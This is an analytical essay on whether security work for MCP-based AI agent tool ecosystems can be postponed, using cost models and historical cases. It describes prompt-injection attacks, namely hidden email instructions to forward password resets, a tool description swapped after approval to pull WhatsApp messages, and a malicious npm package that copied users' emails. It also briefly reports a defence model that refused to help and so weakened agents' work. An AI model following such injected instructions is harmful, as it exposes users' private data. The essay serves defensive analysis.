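# Arguments for and against deferring safety work on AI tool ecosystems until the technology matures

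## AI tool ecosystems and the proposal to secure them later

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software, known as tools, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or buy a ticket. Independent developers, rather than the company behind the agent, supply many of these tools. Shared protocols connect the tools to agents, and public lists and marketplaces distribute them. Together, the agents, tools, protocols, lists and marketplaces form an AI tool ecosystem.

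Much of this ecosystem now runs on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024. In the Latent Space interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), its designers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers trace it to the number of connectors needed without a common protocol. Linking each of M applications to each of N services separately takes M × N connectors, but with a common protocol each application and each service needs only one. OpenAI and Google announced support in the spring of 2025. A year later, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) called it the de facto standard and warned that its spread "has outpaced the development of its security model."

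People who accept that this gap exists have different views on how to address it. Safety work here means any effort to prevent harm from the ecosystem, including ordinary security measures, training models to resist attack, and vetting tools. Some builders and researchers hold that much of this work can wait until the technology settles. Deferral means deliberately postponing the work until then, rather than never having considered it.

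### One request, from mailbox to booking

Suppose a user types: find the invitation to the Lisbon conference in my email, and book me a flight and a hotel.

The request arrives at the host, an application such as a desktop chat program or code editor that runs the model and connects it to tools. The company that offers the assistant wrote the host, which on a personal computer normally runs with the rights of the user who started it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate connection to each outside program that supplies tools, asks the user for consent, enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation. The outside programs should receive only what they need and should not be able to see into one another. The designers deliberately put most of the security burden on the host because they wanted the outside programs to be "extremely easy to build."

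The host sends the request to the language model, which another company may have trained. The model has no permissions of its own. It produces text, and when that text names a tool and the details to pass to it, the host makes the call. The model reads a single stream written by many parties: the host maker's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool by whoever wrote the tool, and later whatever the tools return. In the 2025 interview, MCP's designers advised that a tool should return "a whole jumble of data" and leave the model to sort through it.

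The stream may also include a skill, a downloadable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a task. A travel skill might contain an employer's rules on fares and hotels. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup and reads the full instructions when a skill looks relevant. It can run a skill's scripts without reading them. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources, and auditing any others before use.

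To search the mailbox, the host calls a tool server, which is a program, often written by a third party, that offers tools or data to an agent. It can run on the user's machine or on the internet. Almost anyone can write one. The designers estimated that a first attempt takes half an hour and one or two hundred lines of code, and said that Claude had written many of their example servers. The email server reaches the mailbox with the user's access, usually through a digital token that the mail provider issues after the user clicks "allow." It returns emails, so anyone who has written to the user can put text in front of the model. The travel server similarly returns airline listings and has access to a payment card. Authorization, the rules and checks that decide what an identified user or program may do, is optional in MCP, and NSA analysts found that many implementations don't even verify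 who is calling.

The user probably found the travel server through a registry, a public list from which people find and install tools, servers or packages. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry stores no code. Each entry gives the server's name, a description, launch instructions and a pointer to a package on a public code store such as npm or PyPI. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which identifies the publisher but doesn't show what the server does. The maintainers leave security scanning to the code stores and to the marketplaces that copy the list. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. A person doesn't have to choose the server, either.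 Gooding (2025), in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, quotes Mahesh Murag of Anthropic on an agent that searches the registry during a task, finds an official server and installs it.

By the time the assistant has booked the hotel, software from four or five separate parties may have acted on the user's authority.

### How the request can go wrong

One of the emails in the search results could contain, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's latest password-reset messages to an outside address. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads so that the model will follow them. Security specialists call this form indirect because the attacker never interacts with the assistant and only writes something that it will later process.

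In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to the way language models work. Database software treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can guarantee that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks the user's sentence as an order and a stranger's sentence as content. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy," a component that outsiders can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves. David C also thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully remove the flaw.

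The amount of harm depends on what else the assistant can reach. The software developer Simon Willison coined "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An email tool that can both read and send messages has all three by itself. A tool that only searches the mailbox has no way to send information out until the user adds a travel server that passes details to an outside company. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) conclude that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. They cite a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a Google Calendar event and combined a calendar server with a tool for running code on the user's machine, both of which were working normally.

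Over-broad permissions make every such attack worse. A task may need only one email, but clicking "allow" typically gives the program access to the whole mailbox. In the 2025 interview, the hosts told MCP's designers that an earlier guest wanted narrower permissions, such as access only to emails to a particular person. Most existing permissions control which functions of a service a program may call, but not which content it may access. NSA analysts describe the same defect in a tool server for GitHub, where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket access to act for them, so a compromised tool could read their private projects and publish the contents in public ones.

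One proposed remedy, which David C calls attractively simple, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. The idea came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not send mail or spend money. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also stop the assistant from making a booking based on an outsider's invitation. Safety work of this kind prevents agents from doing some of what people want them for, which is a large part of why deferring it is appealing.

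A malicious tool can do harm without fooling the model. Its author can label it read-only and have it delete files, or keep it harmless for as long as people are checking. In September 2025 the email-delivery company Postmark warned of an npm package called postmark-mcp that impersonated it. The package had built up trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16 began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, traced it to one added line of code. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi guessed from that number that 300 organizations were affected. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies already on people's machines. No model could have detected the theft by reading more carefully, because all it could see was that the email it asked to send had been sent.

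Once a user has approved a server, its operator can often change what it does without triggering a new request for consent. Researchers have combined this kind of hidden change with prompt injection. In a demonstration recounted in the NSA guidance, a malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and replaced that description after its second use. The new text led the assistant to extract messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server that the user had also approved.

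### The view that safety can wait

Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reject deferral, but their paper, *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, contains the fullest published statement of the case for it. They describe a position they call "passive MCP safety," which holds that the safety issues of these systems "are not urgent and can be addressed later." They attribute two arguments to this position.

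One argument for deferring safety work is that stronger models will be safer. Proponents cite Yann LeCun, the AI researcher then at Meta, who drew a comparison with turbojets, where a better engine is also a safer one. They also cite research suggesting that safety improves with scale, and that a model's safety skills are fairly shallow, a matter of recognizing malicious wording and refusing. Attacks by third-party tools arrive as prompt injection, so they argue that these attacks are a special case of a general weakness that better models won't have. The other argument is that performance is what limits agents today, so effort should go into improving it.

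This summary of the case for deferral comes from its opponents, and the sourcing is thin. Every work that Fang and colleagues cite for the two arguments predates MCP's release, so none of them is about this ecosystem. For the claim that performance comes first, they cite a 2023 interview with LeCun and a congressional committee's account of a hearing, whose title includes the statement that AI "poses great risks." They reply that waiting for stronger models would not solve every problem, because interactions among agents, users and third parties require a model to infer hidden intentions as well as spot bad words. They support this with SafeMCP, a test framework in which attacks by simulated tool servers succeeded against current models.

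Builders have given a better reason for waiting. Asked about finer-grained permissions, MCP's designers told Latent Space that in protocol design "adding is easy. Removing is hard." A mistaken feature either stays forever or breaks the software that depends on it when it is removed, so they preferred to wait for concrete cases that the existing protocol could not handle. Their concern about acting too early on poor information does not depend on the problem being small or on models improving. They had just added an authorization scheme, so they were not deferring everything, and although they had no answer yet for vetting servers, they did not suggest ignoring the problem.

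Advice to fix problems later usually combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that waiting will do little harm, or none that can't be repaired; that a later fix will take no more work than an early one; and that somebody will make the fix. With the narrower mailbox permission, for example, attacks on travel assistants may be rare this year, which would make the change less urgent, while thousands of new email servers ship with all-or-nothing access and each will need rewriting. Or the change may stay easy indefinitely and still never happen, because the company that would have to make it loses nothing when a stranger reads the user's mail.

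If better models removed prompt injection, the fix would take little work beyond what AI companies already want to do. The turbojet comparison in the opponents' summary is therefore relevant to both the effort a later fix would take and the likelihood of getting it. The comparison does not apply to a server whose own code copies emails. The summary's other argument, from performance, ranks one kind of work above another for now but does not address what happens to the lower-ranked work later.

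### Where the work can wait

Fang and colleagues divide safety work into model level and system level. The system level needs dividing further because different people control different parts of it. At the model layer, developers can train a model to resist hidden instructions. At the protocol layer, the maintainers of MCP decide what every compliant program must do, including whether authorization is compulsory. At the distribution layer, registries and marketplaces can scan code, check publishers and withdraw bad tools. At the deployment layer, host makers and the organizations that use agents choose which tools to connect, how much access to grant, when to ask a human, and whether to run tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage they can do.

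When one layer of the ecosystem defers security work, that work tends to fall to another. MCP's documentation, which the NSA guidance quotes, acknowledges that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles and leaves them to implementers. When work on the official registry began in May 2025, its maintainer Tadas Antanavicius told the community, in a statement Gooding quotes, that the team was "deferring opportunities like source code scanning, tool poisoning countermeasures, etc." until after a first version. The registry's current documentation assigns scanning to the code stores and the marketplaces. The last layer is the host application. Contributors to Model Context Protocol observed in March 2026 that most hosts treat installation as the sign that a tool deserves trust, but the user who installed it may well have assumed that someone earlier in the chain had checked it.

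Whether deferral is wise therefore depends on how much effort early safety work takes, how much of the problem stronger models will remove, and how the effort needed for a fix changes as more software comes to depend on the unfixed version. It also depends on whether companies return to the work they put off and whether anyone can undo the harm done in the meantime. The answers may differ from layer to layer.

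## A model for choosing between acting now and waiting

The narrower mailbox permission discussed earlier would show an assistant only the emails that a task needs. MCP's maintainers, mail providers and developers of email servers could build it this year. They could also wait until the technology settles and build it then if attacks through email still matter. A model with two periods, now and later, is enough to show what the choice depends on.

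Building the permission now takes work in every case. If attacks through email persist and the permission is the right defense against them, that work solves the problem. If stronger models remove the problem, the permission was unnecessary. If attackers move to a route the permission doesn't cover, the builders have spent their effort and still need a different fix.

Waiting takes no work at first, but some users lose data in the meantime. The builders know more by the second period, but the fix will probably take more effort, and they may never build it.

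### The condition for acting now

Let C be the cost of acting now, p the chance that the problem persists and the early design fits it, and H the expected harm while people wait. With probability q, somebody makes the fix later at a cost of g·C, where g is the factor by which the cost has grown. The model divides this later cost by 1 + r, where r is the discount rate over the waiting period, because later costs weigh less than present ones. With probability 1 − q, nobody ever makes the fix, and D is the resulting harm, already discounted to the present. Harm and cost have to be in the same unit, which is hard to achieve for harms such as a leaked mailbox.

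If the early design would have fitted, people who wait can expect to lose

H + q·g·C/(1+r) + (1−q)·D.

If it would not have fitted, they lose some other amount, L. That could be nothing, because the problem went away, or a great deal, because it took a form nobody foresaw. An ill-fitting early design makes no difference to L, so people who acted early lose L as well. The expected cost of acting now is therefore C + (1−p)·L, and the expected cost of waiting is p times the expression above, plus (1−p)·L. The term (1−p)·L stands on both sides and cancels. Acting now wins when

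C < p × [H + q·g·C/(1+r) + (1−q)·D].

The risk of a bad fit still enters the model through p. Early builders spend C in every case but benefit only in the share p of cases where they guessed right.

The terms cancel only if a wrong early design is harmless. MCP's designers would dispute that, since they have remarked that removing a feature is hard. If removing a failed feature costs R, the left-hand side becomes C + (1−p)·R and the case for acting early weakens. The case strengthens if a failed design still blocks a few attacks.

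### Two worked cases

In this example, r is 0.1 and C is 1, so every other figure is a multiple of the cost of acting now. The remaining numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose first that the fix is a change to the protocol, and that more software depends on the protocol every month. The later fix costs three times as much (g = 3), there is an 80 percent chance that somebody makes it (q = 0.8), the harm while waiting is modest (H = 0.2), and the harm from never fixing the problem is large (D = 5). The bracket is then 0.2 + 2.18 + 1.00, or about 3.38, and acting now is better if p exceeds about 0.30. That threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because p combines two chances. If there is a 60 percent chance that the problem outlasts the next few generations of models, and a 50 percent chance that today's design would fit it, p is 0.30 and the two options are about equally good.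 If removing a failed design costs as much as building it did, the threshold rises to about 0.46.

Now suppose the fix is a warning message in one company's host application, which the company can update on every machine at any time. The cost doesn't grow (g = 1), the company is certain to do the work (q = 1), and waiting causes little harm (H = 0.05). The bracket comes to about 0.96. Waiting is better even when the early design is sure to be right (p = 1), because delay saves 0.09 in discounted cost and causes only 0.05 of harm.

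The second result is fragile. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company never does the work, and D is again 5, the bracket rises to 1.78 and acting now is better once p exceeds about 0.56, even though the fix is no more expensive. A catastrophic D outweighs the other terms, and at 500 the threshold in the protocol case falls below 1 percent. The effect reverses when D, the harm from never fixing the problem, is less than the discounted cost of the later fix, because the company then does better by never fixing the problem than by fixing it later.

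### What a month's wait can be worth

The best-known model of security spending, which the accounting researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, deals with how much to spend. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that this model is static and cannot address when to spend. For timing, economists use real options. A real option is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to invest later. Option value is the benefit of keeping that choice open until more is known.

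Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to security in a 2003 article on the "wait-and-see approach", using an invented firm. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues repeat the example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). The firm's security chief wants to hire consultants for a year for a nonrefundable fee of $1 million. Their work will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and after one month the firm will know which. Hiring them at once saves an expected $1.44 million over the year, or $440,000 after the fee. If the firm instead waits a month and hires them only if the higher figure proves true, the expected net saving is $600,000. The option to wait is worth the difference, $160,000. By waiting, the firm takes an even chance of giving up $200,000 in savings during the first month, but it avoids an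 even chance of losing $520,000 on consultants who cost more than they save.

This is a respectable argument for deferral, and it doesn't require anyone to be careless or short-sighted. It does assume that the fee stays at $1 million (g = 1) and that the firm acts on what it learns (q = 1). Waiting loses its advantage if the fee rises by about a third during the month, or if there is more than about a 27 percent chance that the finance chief, having put the contract off once, never approves it.

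The firm can also learn from other firms' breaches. In a second version of the example, it joins a group whose members report their breaches to one another, and it can use those reports to predict its own monthly savings with 85 percent accuracy. Its best policy is then to hire at once if the reports predict high savings and wait if they predict low savings. This yields an expected $646,000, which is better than waiting regardless of the prediction. The policy pays only if the predictions are more than 72 percent accurate. An agent platform whose operators pooled reports of malicious tools would likewise have less reason to learn by waiting.

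### Letting attackers find the weak points

Security departments often don't know which of the many possible attacks they face is the easiest. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled this situation as an "iterated weakest link". A defender owns a $1 million asset that faces 25 possible threats, each with its own countermeasure at a known price. The defender can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack, provided it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender can then block that attack, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

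Fraud on British payment cards followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, as they had expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to cash machines abroad and to purchases that did not require the physical card. Many banks then began issuing PIN readers for online payments.

The table shows the defender's best strategy at four levels of uncertainty about attack costs, both when the defender has only one chance to build defences and when it can add more after each round.

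| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences built, single chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences built at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, a defender who can respond later builds fewer defences at the start and suffers more attacks, yet the return on security spending rises from 31.2 to 52.8 percent because less of the money goes on threats that never appear. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are side effects of a sensible strategy. But even at the highest uncertainty in the table, this defender still builds three defences before the first attack, so the model supports reducing early effort but not eliminating it. When Böhme and Moore add sunk costs, which a defender cannot recover, the best level of early effort at moderate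 uncertainty rises.

*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a product's release. In the extended model, this work reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. A developer who examines a design for weaknesses before shipping it learns some of what an attack would otherwise have revealed.

Reactive defence works in this model because the defender notices each attack, survives it and can fix the vulnerability before the next round. The fake Postmark package did not reliably meet any of these conditions, since it worked unnoticed and installed copies kept working after it was removed from npm. The modelled attacker also attacks only once per round, whereas an attack that works on one user of a shared tool can work on all the others within hours.

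### When users bear the harm

Both of these security models include only the defender's own losses. Böhme and Moore state this limit and add that public policy may still be necessary to offset the harm that private under-investment does to others. Gordon and colleagues note the same limit, and the executives they interviewed gave little or no thought to outsiders' losses when deciding how much to spend.

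Counting those losses can reverse the answer. Suppose that in the consultants example each breach costs the firm's customers as much as it costs the firm, so that the work prevents either $80,000 or $400,000 of harm a month. Hiring at once is then worth an expected $1.88 million after the fee, compared with $1.7 million for waiting a month. The firm's uncertainty is the same as before and its reasoning is still sound, but it counts only half of the harm.

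The effect is harsher in the two-period model. In the protocol case, where g = 3 and D = 5, a company might have to pay for the whole fix but bear only a tenth of the harm. Its D is then 0.5, while the later fix would cost it 2.73 in today's terms. It will never make the fix, so its own q is 0 and its bracket is 0.02 + 0.5, or 0.52. Waiting therefore beats acting even at p = 1, although the harm to everyone affected comes to 5.2 times the cost of fixing the problem now. The company can still sincerely call its decision deferral, because there is no single moment when it decides to abandon the work.

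### Which mistake is harder to reverse

Environmental economists used the same ideas about learning and delay to argue for protecting things early. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied choices that destroy something for good. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if indifferent to risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

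*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a short proof that learning before choosing never lowers the expected benefit. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now or leave it wild, and will learn before the second period what the land is worth in each state. Write B(0) for the second-period benefit of wild land and B(1) for that of developed land. If the land is still wild, the planner can choose the better use after learning, so the expected benefit is E[max(B(0), B(1))]. Without learning, the planner would have to choose the use that is better on average, worth max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value. Developed land has no option value because its use can't be changed after the planner learns more.

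A wild perennial relative of corn illustrates the size of the effect. It grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might one day yield a cheaper crop. On partly hypothetical figures, developing its habitat has expected future benefits of $3.11 billion, against $0.76 billion for preserving it. The option value is still $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

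The irreversibility effect favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which is not always the one that looks more cautious. On an agent platform, broad mailbox access is a good candidate for the choice that is hard to undo, like the road through the forest. A provider that starts with narrow permissions can widen them later without breaking anything, but if it starts with broad ones, thousands of servers will come to rely on them. The theft of emails can't be undone either. But a compulsory protocol feature is also hard to remove, as MCP's designers pointed out, so the same theorem can support leaving it out until its design is right.

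Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, compares two kinds of irreversibility. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on scrubbers, which is a reason to wait for better information, but lasting damage to an ecosystem is a reason to act sooner. In his first model, the whole cost of ending pollution is sunk, and the future damage from each unit of pollution changes randomly over time. Without uncertainty, society should act when the expected damage from another unit of emissions equals the cost of preventing it. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ−1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the future becomes more volatile. With a discount rate of 4 percent, volatility of 20 percent a year and no upward trend in damage, γ is 2, so society should wait until the expected damage is twice the cost of preventing it.

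That is a large premium on waiting, but the model assumes that harm rises in proportion to pollution and never reaches a point of collapse. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the trade-off between lasting pollution and wasted investment in a two-period model. According to Pindyck, Kolstad finds that once the cost of a policy is at least partly sunk, uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether society should do more or less at the start. People who cite uncertainty about AI agents as a reason to wait or to hurry also need a premise about which loss will last longer.

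The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis makes the opportunity to gather new information a condition of this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that learning does not depend on development, as when botanists study a wild grass without bulldozing its valley. Agent platforms only partly fit that assumption. Researchers can learn a good deal from staged attacks such as those in SafeMCP, but MCP's designers wanted concrete cases from real use before refining permissions, and real use exposes users' mailboxes to attack. On other points there is little left to learn, such as whether impostors publish malicious tools in a registry, because one already has.

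### The dilemma of control

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes the dilemma of control, also called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time those effects are plain, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma affects every term in the two-period model, because p starts low, and by the time it has risen, g has risen too and q may have fallen.

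Changing a technology later is difficult partly because other systems come to depend on its original design. The difficulty is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is. The developer of a popular email server, for example, would have to rewrite working code to accept narrower permissions, and would gain nothing from the change.

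The dilemma is weaker where the harm is already familiar. Developers don't need years of experience with agents to know that a server should check who is calling it. The dilemma is stronger for questions such as how several agents should share a user's authority, where an early rule could easily be wrong.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can later reverse or correct, and keeping the technology open to control after it has spread, rather than relying on better forecasting. On an agent platform, that could mean a way to withdraw a bad server from every machine that has installed it, or a protocol whose older versions expire on a known date. Such measures lower g without requiring anyone to guess the final design.

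The two-period model can estimate what these measures are worth. In the protocol case with p at 0.25, the full fix isn't worth making now, because the bracket comes to only 0.85 and the fix costs 1. A measure that kept the later cost from growing, so that g stayed at 1 instead of reaching 3, would save at least 0.36 in expectation. The builders would be right to postpone the permission and spend up to about a third of its cost this year on making sure they can still add it later.

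## What early safety work can cost

In the two-period model, the builders know C, the cost of acting now. For a shared protocol, engineering hours are often the smallest part of C. An early measure also makes work for everyone who implements the protocol, deters some users and, if the design is wrong, may stay in place for years. The strongest argument for waiting rests on these costs, and MCP's designers made much of that argument from experience in an April 2025 interview with Latent Space.

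### Keeping the protocol small

Anthropic can change its own desktop application whenever it likes, but a change to MCP affects hosts and servers built by people the maintainers have never met. The designers therefore wanted to add only features they were very sure about, and to let developers try unofficial extensions until there was wide agreement that one deserved permanent support.

MCP's designers also expected some needs to disappear. One early MCP server, called sequential thinking, gave a model a structured way to reason step by step. A developer can build such a server in a few days, while training the same ability into a model takes far longer. But the designers noted that models do eventually gain such abilities, and a permanent protocol feature for step-by-step reasoning would then have served no purpose.

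Model Context Protocol's published design principles state that "Models improve faster than protocols evolve." When a proposed feature exists mainly to make up for current models' limitations, the maintainers therefore ask whether better models will make it unnecessary. The principles add that this does not excuse ignoring present problems. The rule plausibly covers a protocol feature that helps today's models spot hidden instructions, but not a check on who is calling a server, because a better model does nothing to establish the caller's identity.

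One of MCP's early design guesses, though unrelated to safety, proved hard to reverse. The designers expected AI applications to become more stateful, with servers remembering each client from one request to the next. Their original design for remote servers kept a connection open indefinitely, which they later called "a tall order for anyone operating at scale." A revision in March 2025 relaxed this but kept sessions, so companies running many copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or make the copies share their records. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now houses MCP, describes a release candidate that removes sessions from the protocol layer. Getting there took more than a year, with some of the world's largest technology companies pushing for the change. A compulsory safety feature based on a bad guess could have been just as hard to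 remove.

### Authorization, permissions and vetting

The first version of MCP ran only on the user's own machine. In *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP*, a 2026 Stack Overflow interview, Soria Parra explained that authorization did not seem very important then because a local server already has the user's full access. It became important with remote servers, and the designers turned to OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program access without giving it their password.

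The designers kept this scheme small too. It did not cover local servers because it relied on web request headers that local connections lack. Some developers wanted separate support for API keys, the secret strings that many services use to identify a customer. The designers replied that a server could already show an OAuth page where users could paste in the key. That would be clumsy for users, but no host or server would have to support a second mechanism.

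OAuth turned out to fit MCP badly. It mostly assumes that the parties know each other in advance, whereas MCP is supposed to connect any client to any server, so the maintainers had to extend OAuth. By June 2025, they had already moved logins and the issuing of access tokens from MCP servers to a separate authorization server (Parecki, 2025). Soria Parra named OAuth as the main reason MCP can be hard to implement.

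Supporters of deferral can fairly cite this episode, because a compulsory scheme built on OAuth as it stood in November 2024 would probably have had flaws that its designers didn't foresee. But the maintainers found the problems by building a scheme and putting it into use, and waiting longer would not have revealed them. The late start is also hard to attribute to oversight, since Soria Parra says the team had anticipated remote connections from the beginning. Some commentators excused the missing authentication because it was still early days, but Lane (2025) argues in *No Auth on Initial MCP Was Not A Bug* that it was a deliberate feature.

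MCP's designers were waiting for a concrete case for narrower permissions, which programmers call scopes. It had to include a prototype, built as an MCP extension, and proof that it gave users a good experience. The designers also suspected that some complaints about authorization came from servers that tried to do too much. A server that needs permission from twenty services might work better as twenty small servers. Splitting it up would limit which services each server can reach, but a server that handles only email could still read the entire mailbox.

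The designers did not yet know how to vet servers. They contrasted Apple's app store, which uses automated checks and teams of reviewers, with open code stores such as npm, and doubted that Apple's approach would suit an open-source ecosystem. One of the interviewers thought that ratings and download counts could even make things worse, because a compromised update does the most damage when people already trust the package. The fake Postmark package later worked this way. The interviewer suggested that people inspect the traffic between host and server, which is reasonable for programmers but of little use to someone booking a hotel.

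By 2026 Soria Parra was comparing the problem to the wider web. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use, provides no way to check whether a site is honest, and a site's security certificate confirms only who runs it. He recommended that companies keep a list of trusted servers and check that each installed copy matches the approved version.

The designers' warning that removal is hard is a good argument for leaving vetting out of the protocol, but it gives a marketplace no reason to delay vetting. A marketplace can start reviewing servers, change its criteria or stop reviewing altogether without breaking anyone's software. Anthropic curates its own marketplace, while the protocol does not specify which servers are trustworthy.

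### Performance first

Advocates of putting performance first on agent platforms are hard to find. The hearing summary that Fang and colleagues cite for this view, the House Oversight Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Poses Great Risks but Safe Integration Will Yield Positive Results* (2023), supports it only weakly. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked how to make AI safe "without stifling innovation." Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came closest to the performance-first view. He wanted American scientists and companies to invent the future first, after which the government could "work on the edges where you have misuse." But he also warned the subcommittee to expect terrorists to use the technology.

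In June 2023, LeCun made a related argument, comparing worries about future AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). He argued that people can't picture how to make something safe before it exists. He was talking about AI taking over the world, and the argument has little force for email servers that thousands of people have already installed.

More recent statements are about speed in general. In the House Oversight Committee's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members promised to remove "unnecessary obstacles" to responsible AI in government. MCP's design principles are more relevant. When a "correct" design creates friction for implementers, the maintainers consider whether a "good enough" one would serve the ecosystem better, and they prefer evidence from real use to hypothetical arguments. The designers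 had told Latent Space that the biggest obstacle to the next wave of AI capabilities might be models' limited ability to interact with the outside world. They were also wary of formal standards bodies, whose procedures could slow the project in a fast-moving field.

One reasonable argument against early safeguards is that they can drive users away. An assistant that asks permission at every step saves its user less time, so some people stop using it. They lose its benefits, and designers see fewer of the concrete problems they learn from. Some of those who leave will switch to a competitor with no safeguards and be less protected than before.

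Opponents of deferral have themselves produced experimental evidence that safeguards reduce performance. Fang and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote everything a tool returned to keep the useful information and remove anything malicious. Attacks generally succeeded less often and did less harm, but the agents also did worse at their tasks because the second model sometimes failed to extract the useful information or refused to help.

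The friction a safeguard adds can cost far more than building it. If a confirmation takes ten seconds and each user sees twenty a week, a thousand users lose about 56 hours a week, and a million users lose about 56,000. In the two-period model, friction adds a term F to the cost of acting now. F represents the benefits that users lose before the later fix would have arrived. If F is as large as the cost of building the safeguard, the threshold for p in the worked protocol case rises from about 0.30 to about 0.59.

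Not all safety work has this effect. A registry can scan packages before listing them without adding to the time a user spends booking a flight. The performance-first argument is strongest against measures that interrupt users or restrict what agents can do, and weak against checks that run in the background. The claim that nothing can be learned from unused systems is also weak where the danger is already familiar.

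### A secure payment system that few people used

People who warn against early security design can point to Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), a standard for online card payments. MasterCard and Visa called for such a standard in February 1996, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Secure Electronic Transaction (SET)*, and IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others helped write it. Online shops were already using SSL, which encrypts the connection between a customer's browser and the shop. SSL does not protect the card number once it arrives, so a dishonest shop can misuse it, and a thief who breaks into the shop's computers may be able to steal it.

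SET closed that gap by having the customer's computer encrypt the order for the merchant and separately encrypt the card details so that only the merchant's bank could read them. The computer also added a digital signature, so that nobody could alter the amount and the merchant could check that the customer was the real cardholder. In *Failures of SET Implementation*, Jarupunphol and Mitchell judged SET arguably the most secure way to pay by card online.

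To use the SET payment standard, a customer had to register for a digital certificate, install a program called a wallet and enter a password before buying anything. The industry had spent "three to four long years" on the standard by the time American Banker's *Electronic Commerce* compared it to a can of worms. Roberts (1998) asked in *On your mark, get SET, wait!* whether companies needed a new technology when the old one worked. In American Banker's *SET's Not Ready to Go*, the analyst Christopher Stevens predicted that even if the technical problems were solved and merchants installed the software, SET's backers would still lack a "good story for consumers." Banks and merchants were also waiting for each other. David reported in *Get ready, SET, wait* that three of Australia's four biggest banks wanted to see consumer demand first, while merchants said there would be no mass demand until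 the banks supported the system.

Jarupunphol and Mitchell blame SET's complicated set-up, slow transactions and high cost. They also infer from how hard SET was to use that ordinary users probably had little or no part in its design, but they cite no record of the design process. Security was partly to blame, since it included the certificates and wallets that kept customers away. But much of that burden came from where the designers had put the protection. Visa later proposed a version, 3D SET, that moved customers' certificates from their own computers to a secure server.

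Later events suggest that incentives mattered at least as much. Banks went on to promote 3-D Secure, which can ask shoppers for a password during a purchase. Shoppers know it as Verified by Visa or MasterCard SecureCode. Murdoch and Anderson, in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*, suggested that it might be a "textbook example of how not to design an authentication protocol." Yet it had more than 200 million registered cardholders by 2010. Anderson wrote that year on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that it had succeeded because merchants who used it could pass liability for fraud back to the banks. They also paid lower fees, according to *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?*.

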